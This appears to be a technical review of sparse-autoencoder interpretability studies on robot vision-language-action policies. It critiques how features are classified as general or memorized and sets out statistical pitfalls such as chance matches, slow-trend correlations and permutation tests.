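Here $z_g$ is a list of numbers for feature $g$, usually three, and $D_g$ holds the same number of directions. With one number per feature, the method reduces to a form of SAE. The length of $z_g$ as a vector gives the strength of the feature, and its position within the three-dimensional block can distinguish varieties of the same thing. For example, the codes (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) both have length 3, so a heatmap of lengths would give them the same colour even if one stood for a marker lying on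 a table and the other for a marker in the gripper.

In the open-source VLA MolmoAct2, the study found that feature F2973 at layer 7 activates on markers. Its position within the block shifts as the marker's appearance changes during the task. F2571, in the same layer, activates on the robot, and different regions of the block correspond to different parts of the arm. At layer 13, the position of F937 reflects both how far the gripper is open and which side of it a patch shows. An SAE trained on the same data splits F937 into two features, one for each side, so a conventional heatmap would need two rows to show the gripper.

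The study reports many more object features across the models and layers examined. Each response has a location in the image, so researchers can also compare that location with an object's true position in a simulator.

### Separate rows for cameras and words

Swann and colleagues plotted F225 and two other features for the episode with the ladle, the black pot and the lid, with separate rows for the cameras and the words. All three features come from a separate SAE trained on these finer-grained vectors. Their online viewer sorts the word rows by peak strength.

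F225 responds to nouns in the instruction but not to verbs such as "put" and "remove", or to either camera. This pattern holds in other episodes.

F1659 responds to both images and words. Its strongest camera responses all come from episodes with lids and pots, and they peak when the lid goes onto the pot. The word it responds to most is "pot", or the space beside it when "pot" ends the instruction. In the ladle episode, the rows for the wrist camera, "pot" and "black" are active together, while the other rows have a similar shape but are much weaker. If all the rows had been pooled into one, a researcher might have named the feature "placement", because its burst coincides with a placement. The separate rows link it to pots, and Swann and colleagues classify it as memorized.

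F1881 is prominent in every episode, but they could not interpret it. It is strong and almost constant on the main camera, weaker and more intermittent on the wrist camera, and active on every word they highlighted. Its rows for "black" and "pot" are nearly identical, so they suggest it may link words that refer to the same thing. However, they found no readable pattern in how it changes over time.

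Swann and colleagues suspect that finer-grained features need more training data. The results of the block-sparse study are consistent with this. It trained on about 52 million token activations from 45,344 episodes and found many features that connect images with words. One of them, F1777 in layer 3 of π0.5, activates on containers in both camera views and on the words for them, and different container words occupy different regions of the block. But the two studies also differ in method, so the extra data may not explain these features.

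Token-level rows can also mislead, because a bright camera row doesn't prove that the camera shows what the feature represents. In π0.5, every image token can draw on every other token, so information can move away from the token where it entered. For example, F2113 in layer 7 varies with the gripper's position in space but activates mainly on otherwise unused image tokens near the robot's base. The policy receives joint angles, not the gripper's coordinates, so the network must have computed this position or inferred it from the images.

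### How the rows change with layer and model

Swann and colleagues compared the 15 most active features in each layer they recorded for a single π0.5 episode. The heatmap rows for backbone layer 0 resemble the input, while those for layers 5 and 11 show clear bursts. Rows toward the end of the backbone look more like those of the action expert. They attribute this resemblance to training, during which the backbone learned to predict its own action tokens.

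The researchers trained another SAE on SigLIP, an image encoder not trained on robot data, to test whether the readable features existed before robot training. Its heatmap was much denser and had no bursts tied to events. They conclude that the features emerge during robot training. But SigLIP also lacks the language-model layers in which the readable features appear, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robot training. Layer 5 of PaliGemma before any robot training would have been a closer match.

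In the action expert, the heatmap looks like a series of blocks. One group of features is active during a phase of the movement until a grasp interrupts it, and then another group becomes active. Swann and colleagues interpret these features as motion primitives, each encoding a characteristic direction of movement. The pattern appears in both versions of π0.5, even though the LIBERO version outputs gripper movements and the DROID version outputs joint positions. The edges of the blocks are less exact than they look, because each column averages 50 planned actions and can include part of the next phase.

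OpenVLA has no action expert, and its rows resemble those of π0.5's backbone. OpenVLA's rows look sparser, but the classifier labels an even smaller share of its features as general.

Phase-specific rows also appear in policies of other designs. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) studied ordinary VLAs alongside world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. Their clearest example is Cosmos Policy, which predicts the two together. Across two simulated episodes, one feature is active during grasps and another while the robot lifts and carries. A third, which they label memorized, is active in only one episode, near the release. They also plotted traces for π0, π0.5 and several other policies, and report that features they class as predictive tend to switch on before or across a change of phase.

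Mai and colleagues print the task phases above the traces, so a reader doesn't have to infer them from the frames. To assign a dominant phase to a feature, they use the state of the robot and objects when they have it, and otherwise estimate the phase from how much of the episode has passed. With that estimate, a feature that only followed elapsed time would appear to follow the task phases.

Even with accurate phase labels, a phase-specific row may reflect something simpler than the phase. In *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a linear classifier trained on activations from MolmoBot's action expert clearly separated reach, grasp, transport and place. The researchers then froze the arm for several actions. Doing this during the reach shifted the classifier's output toward "grasp" and raised the share of planned steps that commanded a closed gripper by 43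 percentage points. Doing it during the placement mostly left the output at "place" but lowered that share by 68 points.

The study's explanation is that the arm usually stops in demonstrations when the gripper opens or closes, so the policy treats a motionless arm as a change of phase. In a heatmap of ordinary episodes, a feature that responds to grasping and one that responds to a stopped arm would produce nearly the same row.

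Contact detection was more robust in a similar test. A classifier trained on MolmoBot's backbone detected contact with the object with 91.3% accuracy in ordinary episodes. It still performed well above chance when the researchers moved the object into the gripper too early or removed it mid-grasp, so it can't have relied only on when contact normally occurs.

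## From one episode to a label for the feature

When a trace lines up with a grasp in one episode, the researcher has only a candidate name for the feature. Swann and colleagues check some candidates by hand against the rest of the dataset, then use a classifier to sort the thousands of features they can't inspect individually. They judge separately whether a feature is interpretable and whether it is general or memorized.

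### Labeling by hand

The researcher starts with a randomly chosen episode in the Activation Viewer and picks candidate features that show bursts of activation or sustained activation. Features that activate too weakly to appear among the viewer's rows can't be picked from that episode.

Next, the researcher searches the whole dataset for the candidate feature's strongest activations. A precomputed index returns the timesteps where the feature peaks, along with ten diverse episodes ranked by maximum activation. A general feature should peak at the same kind of event in several episodes and tasks, while a memorized one should peak in one or a few episodes and activate much more weakly in those ranked below them. The researcher then opens these episodes in the viewer to check that the bursts or long stretches of activation recur.

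To receive a label, the feature must meet all three criteria in the relevant column:

| Evidence | General | Memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Trace in the top episodes | Bursts match the same kind of event | Activation is sustained |
| Spread | The pattern recurs in held-out episodes | The top episodes cluster around one or two visual scenes |
| Statistics for the whole dataset | The feature is active in a large part of it | The feature is active in a small part of it |

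If the search results are ambiguous, the researcher leaves the feature out.

Here, "held-out" means only that the researcher had not yet used the episodes to label the feature. For π0.5, the episodes still come from the policy's training data. If the pattern recurs in them, the label describes more than the episodes that suggested it. But this doesn't test how the feature responds to scenes that are new to the policy.

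### Four statistics for each feature

To sort the remaining features, Swann and colleagues summarise each one with four numbers. Let $z_t^{(e)}$ be the feature's strength at timestep $t$ of episode $e$, and let $T^{(e)}$ be the episode's length. Let $E^+$ be the set of episodes, out of the $N$ in the dataset, in which the strength is above zero at least once.

Episode coverage is the share of episodes in which the feature is ever active:

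$$c = \frac{|E^+|}{N}$$

The mean onset count measures how often the feature switches on. It relies on a state $s_t$, which starts at 0 and follows this rule:

$$s_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_t > 0.1 \\ 0 & \text{if } z_t = 0 \\ s_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each change from 0 to 1 is an onset. Averaging over the active episodes gives

$$\bar{o} = \frac{1}{|E^+|}\sum_{e \in E^+} o^{(e)}, \qquad o^{(e)} = \sum_{t} \max(0,\ s_t - s_{t-1})$$

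Mean peak activation averages the highest strength in each active episode:

$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{|E^+|}\sum_{e \in E^+} \max_t z_t^{(e)}$$

Relative run length is the average duration of an activation, as a fraction of the episode:

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{|E^+|}\sum_{e \in E^+} \frac{1}{T^{(e)}} \cdot \frac{\sum_t s_t^{(e)}}{o^{(e)}}$$

In an invented eight-step trace, a feature has strengths 0, 0.04, 0.12, 0.08, 0.11, 0.06, 0 and 0. The feature switches on at the third step and stays on through the sixth, because its strength doesn't return to zero until the seventh. The trace has one onset, a peak of 0.12 and a relative run length of 4/8 = 0.5. A simpler rule that counted the feature as on only above 0.1 would find two onsets, each starting a one-step run. Swann and colleagues use the two-level rule to keep noise from creating extra onsets.

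Coverage is the share of episodes in which a feature activates, however similar those episodes are. The LIBERO-Object tasks all share one base scene, and their 454 episodes make up 27% of the LIBERO collection. A feature that responded only to this scene would have a coverage of 0.27, within the range of 0.2 to 0.9 that Swann and colleagues describe as typical of general features.

### The classifier

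A logistic regression combines the four statistics into a probability that the feature is general:

$$u = w_0 + w_1\bar{o} + w_2 c + w_3\bar{a} + w_4\bar{\ell}, \qquad P(\text{general}) = \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Swann and colleagues fitted one classifier for LIBERO and another for DROID. Each used 30 hand-labeled features from a single layer, 15 general and 15 memorized.

| Dataset | Constant $w_0$ | Onset count $w_1$ | Coverage $w_2$ | Peak $w_3$ | Run length $w_4$ | Leave-one-out accuracy |
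|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | −4.20 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 0.52 | −0.36 | 100% |
| DROID | −1.78 | 0.74 | 2.36 | 0.35 | −1.04 | 96.7% |

Leave-one-out accuracy comes from fitting the classifier on 29 features, predicting the label of the remaining one, and repeating this for all 30. The classifier predicted all 30 labels correctly for LIBERO and 29 of 30 for DROID.

This test was easier than the classifier's actual task. The researchers had left out ambiguous features, and their third labeling criterion already used the onset count, coverage and activation strength, so the classifier was partly recovering a rule that helped produce the labels. The sample is also too small to measure rare errors. In layer 5 of the LIBERO backbone, the classifier labels 32 of 2,044 features as general. Mistaking 1.6% of memorized features for general ones would be enough to account for all 32, and a test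 with 15 memorized features could easily miss an error rate that low.

Onset count can affect the LIBERO classification much more than coverage does, although Swann and colleagues interpret their similar coefficients, 1.89 and 1.80, as a sign that they contribute almost equally. The classifier uses raw values, and coverage can't exceed 1, so it adds at most 1.80 to the sum. Going from one onset per episode to four adds 5.67. If the two smaller terms are ignored, a LIBERO feature that averages more than about 2.2 onsets counts as general whatever its coverage. A feature active in a single episode, with three onsets there, would receive a probability of about 0.8 of being general.

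The highlighted LIBERO features fit this pattern. F1129, which marks grasps and placements, scores 0.91, while F445, which responds mainly to the final placement, scores 0.58. Both are active in more than 99% of episodes. Solving the formula for the average number of onsets gives about 2.5 for F1129 and about 1.4 for F445.

### Two features that the classifier gets wrong

Swann and colleagues give two examples of features that look general by eye but that the classifier labels as memorized. F1939, in the LIBERO dictionary, is the feature that they associate with the robot's starting position. It appears in 73% of episodes, whatever the scene or task. Its statistics are $\bar{o} = 1.00$, $c = 0.732$, $\bar{a} = 0.037$ and $\bar{\ell} = 0.127$, which gives

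$$-4.20 + 1.89(1.00) + 1.80(0.732) + 0.52(0.037) - 0.36(0.127) = -1.02$$

and $\sigma(-1.02) = 0.27$. Raising its coverage to 100% would lift the probability only to 0.37. In LIBERO, a feature for something that happens once per episode has almost no chance of counting as general, even if it responds in every episode.

F1381, in the DROID dictionary, responds to lids of many kinds. Its statistics are $\bar{o} = 1.00$, $c = 0.226$, $\bar{a} = 0.065$ and $\bar{\ell} = 0.990$:

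$$-1.78 + 0.74(1.00) + 2.36(0.226) + 0.35(0.065) - 1.04(0.990) = -1.51$$

This gives a probability of 0.18. The long activation lowers the score, but a very brief one would still give only 0.38. The larger problem is that the word "lid" appears in the instructions of only 135 of the 2,000 episodes. An ideal lid detector that switched on once, briefly, in exactly those episodes would score about 0.29.

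From these cases, Swann and colleagues conclude that the classifier probably underestimates the number of general features. They suggest adjusting coverage for the diversity of the dataset, or adding a measure of consistency across scenes that doesn't depend on how often a feature activates. The consistency measure could also correct the opposite error, in which the classifier labels a feature general because of several bursts in one episode.

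The onset threshold of 0.1 is also a problem in the two examples, because both features have mean peaks below it. F1939 has a mean peak of 0.037, so it can exceed 0.1 in at most 37% of its active episodes. In the others, the published rule records no onset, and the formula for run length divides by zero. To average exactly 1.00 onsets across all its active episodes, the feature would need to average at least 2.7 in those that cross the threshold, which contradicts its description as switching on once, at the start. F1381 has the same problem, since it can cross the threshold in at most 65% of its active episodes.

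The published statistics therefore can't follow from the published definitions if both use the same scale. The researchers may have rescaled the strengths before applying the threshold, or counted at least one onset in every active episode. The paper states that every active episode has at least one onset, although its formula doesn't guarantee this. If the code imposes that minimum, a weak feature that flickered ten times without reaching 0.1 would count as having one onset. The classifier might then label it as memorized because it was weak.

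### Why most features are both interpretable and memorized

To estimate how many features a person can interpret, Swann and colleagues drew 20 at random from each of six dictionaries and judged them by hand. They found 95 of the 120 (79%) interpretable. For three of these dictionaries, they also report how the classifier sorted every feature.

| Dictionary | Interpretable, of 20 sampled | General, of all classified | Memorized |
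|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO, backbone layer 5 | 18 | 32 of 2,044 | 98.4% |
| π0.5, LIBERO, backbone layer 11 | 16 | not listed | not listed |
| π0.5, DROID, backbone layer 5 | 17 | 104 of 2,046 | 94.9% |
| π0.5, DROID, backbone layer 11 | 14 | not listed | not listed |
| OpenVLA, layer 8 | 16 | 8 of 1,775 | 99.5% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 14 | not listed | not listed |

The two sets of results are compatible because a feature can follow something recognisable that occurs in only one place. For example, a feature might stay on whenever the cameras show a particular office. It would count as interpretable because its trace is easy to explain, but the explanation would apply only to that office. Only 1.6% of features in the first dictionary are general, so a random sample of 20 would probably contain none, and nearly all of the 18 interpretable features were probably memorized.

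A high interpretability score is weak evidence about whether a policy has learned reusable skills. A general label also doesn't prove that the feature represents a readable concept. The classifier labels 13% of features as general across layers 0, 11 and 17 of the DROID backbone, compared with 5% in layer 5, yet layer 0's heatmap mostly resembles the raw input.

The statistics also do not justify the label "memorized." They show that a feature responds in few episodes or in long stretches, which could mean that the policy stored those episodes or that the relevant object is rare. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the feature's responses to training episodes with its responses to similar episodes not used in training.

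It isn't clear which episodes OpenVLA had seen. The paper's account of its training is inconsistent about whether the suite was LIBERO-Spatial or LIBERO-Goal, and a description of one OpenVLA heatmap mentions a third suite, LIBERO-Object. The linked checkpoint was tuned on LIBERO-Spatial. If Swann and colleagues used that checkpoint with LIBERO-Goal episodes, its narrow features can't be memories of those episodes from fine-tuning.

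This uncertainty affects one of the paper's main conclusions. Swann and colleagues found that the share of general features rises steadily from LIBERO-Goal to all of LIBERO and then to DROID, and they attribute the rise to larger and more varied training data. But the first step also changes the policy, from OpenVLA to π0.5, and the second changes the classifier. With the LIBERO coefficients, F1939's four statistics give a 0.27 probability that the feature is general, so it would be labeled memorized. With the DROID coefficients, the same statistics give 0.64, so it would be labeled general.

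A comparison within DROID avoids switching classifiers. Swann and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 for different numbers of steps and calculated each layer 5 feature's probability of being general. The median was 0.190 after 10,000 steps, 0.181 after 30,000, 0.179 after 60,000 and 0.181 after 90,000. It was 0.206 for a version trained with knowledge insulation, a technique that protects the backbone's existing abilities during fine-tuning. With ordinary fine-tuning, coverage also fell and run length rose. The researchers expected changes in these directions, but the changes are small, and they say the idea needs more rigorous evaluation.

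### How much of the memorized share comes from the method

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorized features results from how Swann and colleagues built and named their features. They object to averaging all the tokens of a timestep before fitting the SAE, and to having a person name each feature from the episodes that activate it without testing that name on other episodes. In their view, an SAE fitted on individual tokens, with names chosen by a fixed rule and checked on held-out episodes, finds many general features.

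The criticism of naming features by hand applies more to the names than to the share of features classified as memorized. The classifier doesn't use the names, and human judgement affects its results only through the 30 labeled features. When labeling those features, the researchers also check further episodes, though they do this by eye.

Pooling could plausibly raise the share, because image patches make up most of the average and the overall look of a scene may outweigh a signal confined to a few tokens. Grant and colleagues conclude that averaging the 50 action tokens of π0.5 removes the distinction between approaching an object, interacting with it and finishing the task. They infer this from the drop in rollout success with pooled reconstructions, but did not compare the number of general features with and without pooling.

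Ahmed and colleagues don't isolate the effect of pooling either. Besides keeping the tokens separate, they used dictionaries four times as wide as the layer, a different sparsity method, other layers and closed-loop rollouts. Their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, don't include a pooled SAE. They also don't report a memorized share to compare with the earlier figures.

In their OpenVLA results, 15 to 31 features for the policy's next action and 13 to 28 for the state of the robot or scene kept their names when the robot started from new positions, depending on the suite. That is at most 59 of the dictionary's 16,384 features, or 0.36%, compared with the 0.45% that Swann and colleagues class as general in layer 8. The two percentages measure different things, since an unnamed feature might still respond generally to a concept missing from the list. Even so, the OpenVLA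 results don't show that general features make up a large part of the dictionary.

The evidence is stronger for π0.5, where Ahmed and colleagues' failure detector uses 4,425 named features covering 31 concepts. But these features come from attempts at only four LIBERO tasks. A name that still fits a feature when objects move to new positions in the same task may not fit in a different scene, so this evidence supports a weaker form of generality than Swann and colleagues had in mind.

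In a finer-grained trial, Swann and colleagues found fewer than ten features per layer that showed signs of being general, even with dictionaries up to eight times the layer's width. This suggests that pooling doesn't fully explain why so few features seem general. But the trial still averaged each camera's patches, so it doesn't show what a fully token-level SAE would find.

Mai and colleagues applied the same four kinds of statistics to seven policies and found very different shares. They added three measures: whether a feature's direction resembles later activations, whether the feature stays active over the following timesteps, and how well its strength predicts upcoming actions. Their classifier labels each feature as memorized, reactive (responding to what is happening now) or predictive (carrying information about what comes next).

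For π0.5 on LIBERO, this classifier labels 64.1% of the features in the visual stream as memorized, compared with the 97.4% that Swann and colleagues reported across four backbone layers. Mai and colleagues also used one vector per timestep for each stream, so they got the lower figure without a token-level SAE. But they recorded activations near the end of each stream, used rollouts, and fit their classifier to different labels, and any of these changes could have affected the result.

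The shares also vary widely between policies and benchmarks. In the visual streams on LIBERO, they range from 10.3% for LingBot-VA, which predicts future images before it acts, to 99.4% for X-VLA. No single percentage describes how much π0.5 has memorized, because its shares change with the stream and the benchmark. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, its visual share rises to 95.5%, while its action-stream share falls from 44.4% on LIBERO to 19.6%. The action-stream figures come from only 242 active features on LIBERO and 168 on RoboTwin.

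Mai and colleagues had more labeled examples (222 for LIBERO and 96 for RoboTwin), and their classifiers reached cross-validation accuracies of 90.5% and 93.8%. They also avoided the inconsistency between coverage and onsets by using the same threshold for both. But their simpler on-off rule would count two onsets in the eight-step trace described earlier, so their onset counts aren't directly comparable with those of Swann and colleagues.

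Mai and colleagues also treat their labels as uncertain, describing them as weak, probabilistic annotations. They say they didn't force the classes to be balanced, but each of the seven policies has exactly 15 memorized features among the 45 they inspected, probably because of how they chose the sample. For π0.5, they marked another 13 of the 45 as uncertain and excluded them from training.

Behavioral tests give a reason to take memorization seriously without relying on an SAE. Grant and colleagues cite results from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters the LIBERO tasks. Slightly moving the objects reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero, and that of π0.5 to at most 38%. These failures suggest that the policies depend heavily on the layouts they trained on. They don't show how many features are memorized, since a policy with a general grasping feature could still reach for where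 the object was during training.

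## Why a match seen by eye can mislead

When a burst of activation lines up with a grasp, the feature might respond to grasps or to something else that happens at the same moment, or the match might be a coincidence. One episode's heatmap looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other, carefully chosen episodes.

### Events that happen together

When a robot grasps a bowl, the gripper closes, the arm is low, the bowl fills the wrist camera's view and the episode is about a third over. A burst of activation at that moment could be a response to any of these four conditions. Watching ten more episodes of the same task does little to show which one, because the conditions coincide in those episodes too.

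Only the timesteps where two names make different predictions can help a researcher choose between them. Suppose that "gripper closing" and "arm low" agree on 155 of an episode's 160 timesteps. Whatever the feature does, the accuracy of the two names can't differ by more than 5 in 160, or 3%. The researcher needs episodes in which the conditions come apart:

| What the robot does | Gripper closing | Arm low | Object fills wrist view | A third of the way through |
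|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grasp from the table | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Second grasp in a two-object task | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Grasp from a high shelf | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Fingers close beside the object and miss it | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Arm reaches the object but the fingers stay open | no | yes | yes | yes |

If the burst disappears only in the last row, the feature depends on the gripper closing. Some of these cases occur naturally, for example in failed episodes, and researchers can stage the rest in a simulator. The MolmoBot experiments that froze the arm or moved the object into the gripper early used this approach.

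Swann and colleagues associate the LIBERO feature F1939 with the robot's starting position. When it activates, however, the gripper is also empty and nothing on the table has moved, so the feature could be responding to either of those conditions instead. They note that all LIBERO environments share the starting pose, yet the feature is missing from 27% of episodes. Either stronger features push it out of the SAE's limited set of active features in those episodes, or it responds to something narrower than the pose. Returning the arm to its starting pose halfway through an episode would help show whether the feature responds to the pose or to the beginning of the episode.

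Measured positions don't always distinguish events either. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* points out that a grasp and a release can happen at almost the same place, and that the arm can pass through one region in opposite directions. The study therefore also groups events by camera images, robot state and progress through the episode. But when progress is included, a feature that only follows elapsed time can match an event group quite well.

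### Matches that arise by chance

A feature with a single ten-step burst at a random point in a 160-step episode can match the grasp by chance. The burst has 151 possible starting points. If the grasp takes up a 20-step window well inside the episode, the burst overlaps it when it starts within the window or up to nine steps earlier, which gives 29 starting points. The chance of a match is 29/151, or about 19%, so in a heatmap with 100 such rows, about 19 would match the grasp by luck.

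If a reader also accepts a match with a placement or the appearance of an object, the burst can match any of three windows. If the windows are well separated, the chance of a match rises to 87/151, or 58%. Requiring the burst to start within two timesteps of the moment the fingers close lowers the chance to 5/151, or 3%. Eight evenly spaced frames are too far apart to time the closing that precisely, but the recorded gripper position can be used instead.

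Checking more episodes quickly makes chance matches less likely. If all 2,048 features in a dictionary had one randomly placed burst per episode, about 15 would overlap the grasp in all three of three episodes. With ten episodes, the expected number that overlap in all ten is about 0.0001.

This calculation assumes that the bursts fall independently in each episode, but demonstrations of one task go through the same phases in the same order, often at similar times. A feature that switched on around step 55 regardless of what the robot was doing could match the grasp in most of them. Ten matches therefore rule out a randomly timed burst, but the feature could still depend on the time step rather than the grasp.

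The top-ranked episodes that a researcher opens next are also a biased sample. They are chosen for strong activation, so they may share a scene or an object as well as a grasp. A fairer check is to draw 100 grasps at random and count how many coincide with a burst. If bursts coincide with grasps in nine of the ten top-ranked episodes but with only 30 of the 100 random grasps, "grasp" is too broad a name for the feature.

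### Slow trends

Some traces ramp up or drift instead of bursting, and these easily match other slow signals, even unrelated ones. The statistician Udny Yule called such matches "nonsense correlations" in 1926, and neuroscientists have studied them closely because brain activity also drifts.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons with slowly drifting activity over 200 trials, along with an unrelated behavioral signal. A standard regression test showed a significant relationship between them in all 1,000 simulations. Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, found the same problem in real recordings. Of about 40,000 neurons, 70.5% correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin at the time of recording, compared with 4.9% for a series of random numbers. Removing the slow component of the price greatly reduced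 the number of significant correlations.

The cause is that neighbouring values in a slow series are nearly copies of each other, so the series contains fewer independent observations than it has timesteps. For two series in which each value depends on the past only through the value before it, a common approximation is

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx N\,\frac{1-\rho_x\rho_y}{1+\rho_x\rho_y}$$

Here $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the correlations between neighbouring values in each series. With 160 timesteps and both correlations at 0.95, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 8. Two unrelated series like this would typically correlate at around ±0.35, compared with around ±0.08 if the 160 values in each were independent. *History-dependence shapes causal inference of brain-behaviour relationships* (2024) likewise reports that the rate of false matches depends on how strongly each series depends on its own past.

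Smoothing a trace can therefore make it look more meaningful. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) reports that, in recordings of people listening to speech, a very slow component of the speech signal (1 to 1.1 cycles per second) had some of the highest correlations with brain activity. According to the study, this is because slow signals are easy to align, not necessarily because the brain represents them better. Rows from π0.5's action expert carry a similar risk because each value averages 50 planned actions.

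Shuffling the timesteps is a poor control because it destroys the smoothness that causes the problem. A ten-step burst breaks up into scattered single steps, so the real trace looks special by comparison. In Meijer's data, 41.5% of neurons still passed a shuffling test. Testing a feature's name on other timesteps of the same episode is no safer. When Harris fitted a prediction on some time points and tested it on randomly chosen others, the unrelated neurons appeared to improve the prediction in 100% of simulations.

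Harris argues that a correlation between two time series should mean a relationship that holds across repeats of the experiment. For a robot policy, each episode is a repeat. The session permutation test compares how well traces match the events of their own episodes with how well they match the events of other episodes:

$$V = \sum_{e=1}^{S} V(x_e, y_e), \qquad V_\pi = \sum_{e=1}^{S} V(x_e, y_{\pi(e)})$$

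Here $x_e$ is the feature's trace in episode $e$, $y_e$ is that episode's event record, $V(x,y)$ measures how well a trace matches an event record, and $\pi$ reorders the event records among the $S$ episodes. The p-value is the share of all orderings, including the true one, that match at least as well as the true one. In Meijer's data, a version of this test that used prices from other dates reduced the share of significant neurons to 5.6%, close to the 5% expected by chance.

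Suppose that in five episodes of one task, the robot grasps at steps 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100. Feature A switches on two steps after each grasp, so its onsets miss the grasps by a total of 10 steps. Pairing the onsets with the grasps in any of the other 119 orders gives a larger total, so the p-value is 1/120, or 0.8%. Feature B switches on at step 70 every time. By eye, it matches the grasp in the third episode and roughly matches it in two others, but its total is 90 steps in every order, so its p-value is 1. The test can distinguish a feature that tracks elapsed time from one that tracks the grasp, while ten matches by eye might not.

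Five episodes are too few to search a whole dictionary, because about 17 of 2,048 unrelated features could reach a p-value of 1/120 by chance. Ten episodes have 3.6 million possible orderings, which removes that problem. LIBERO has plenty of episodes, about 42 per task, but few tasks in the more varied DROID subset repeat often enough.

The test cannot always distinguish a feature that responds to the grasp from one that tracks how much of the task is complete, because a slow demonstration delays every phase, including the grasp. Comparing episodes of similar length would reduce this problem, but the test still could not separate events that always happen together.

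Harris's linear shift test needs only one episode. It compares the middle part of one series with the matching part of the other, then with parts that start earlier or later. With shifts of up to 19 steps in each direction, the middle part of a 160-step episode is 122 steps long. The result is significant at the 5% level only if the unshifted match is stronger than all 38 shifted ones. In Meijer's data, 4.2% of neurons passed.

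However, this test is guaranteed to control false matches only if one series is stationary, meaning that its statistics across repeats don't depend on the time since the start. Manipulation episodes begin with a reach and usually end with a placement, so neither the traces nor the robot's movements are likely to be stationary. Shifting the trace in a circle also joins its end to its beginning, which puts a sudden jump in the shifted trace. This jump weakens the shifted trace's match and makes the real match look better than it should.

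The strongest of these tests requires the experimenter to control one of the signals. In a simulator, a random number could decide when a cup appears on the table. The experimenter would then check whether the trace matches the real time of appearance better than it matches many other times drawn by the same rule. Grasps in closed-loop rollouts don't allow this, because the robot's earlier actions affect when they happen. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes the same difficulty in animal experiments and develops exact tests for it.

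### What the strongest examples leave out

Suppose a feature peaks at 0.5 in 12 episodes with pot lids and at 0.15 in 400 episodes with other round metal objects. The ten episodes with the highest peaks all show lids, although lids appear in only 3% of the episodes in which the feature is active. Sampling episodes from every activation level, including zero, would show that the feature also responds to other round metal objects.

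In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking out or handling objects. Each list suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings had nothing in common.

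BERT's neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct meanings each across four collections of text. Annotators also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions in the activation space, about the same share as for neurons (20 of 25). Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in that space. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the sentences at the far end differ between collections.

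The study examined neurons and random directions, not SAE features, and it also found some directions whose link to particular words held in all four collections. But the same risk applies to robot policies, because Swann and colleagues fit each dictionary to one collection of episodes and then name its features from that collection. LIBERO's few environments cover only a small part of what a robot might see. A stronger test would be to keep the policy and the dictionary fixed and examine the episodes in a new collection where the feature is strongest.

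### Readable features without learning

An SAE can also find readable features in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A separate language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict which words activated the feature. In many settings, these predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones. Their accuracy fell to near chance when the same word received a new random input vector each time it appeared.

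One explanation is that the structure is already in the input and random weights largely preserve it. Robot episodes have plenty of such structure. For example, when the gripper closes around a bowl, a large part of the wrist image changes, and even an untrained network would pass some of that change on to its activations. The name "grasp" could then correctly describe when a feature is active even if the policy had learned nothing about grasping.

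Heap and colleagues found that features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific words, while those from trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. They also cite contrary results from chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, and from one-layer language models, where the scores did separate the two. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models.

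Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The descriptions of its features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. This small gap is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to that starting point. When the encoder kept its random weights, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

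Their synthetic test is more relevant to the robot studies. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and checked whether SAEs recovered them. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs recovered almost none, even though they reconstructed the activations fairly well. The fourth, TopK, which Swann and colleagues use, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, TopK recovered 43%, mostly the common ones. An SAE might therefore find a direction for grasping, which happens in almost every episode, but miss one for an unusual object. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of the method itself.

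### The seed comparison and the SigLIP baseline

Swann and colleagues offer two reasons to trust their features. The first is that similar traces appear when they retrain the SAE from different random starting weights, or seeds. They compare the top five features in a single LIBERO episode, number 689. They report seven seeds in the text but six in the figure caption.

This comparison makes it less likely that those five traces are accidents of one training run. But five features are only 0.2% of the dictionary, and strong features are probably the easiest to recover. The figure also orders the traces by their consistency with the first seed, so it can't show how often features fail to recur.

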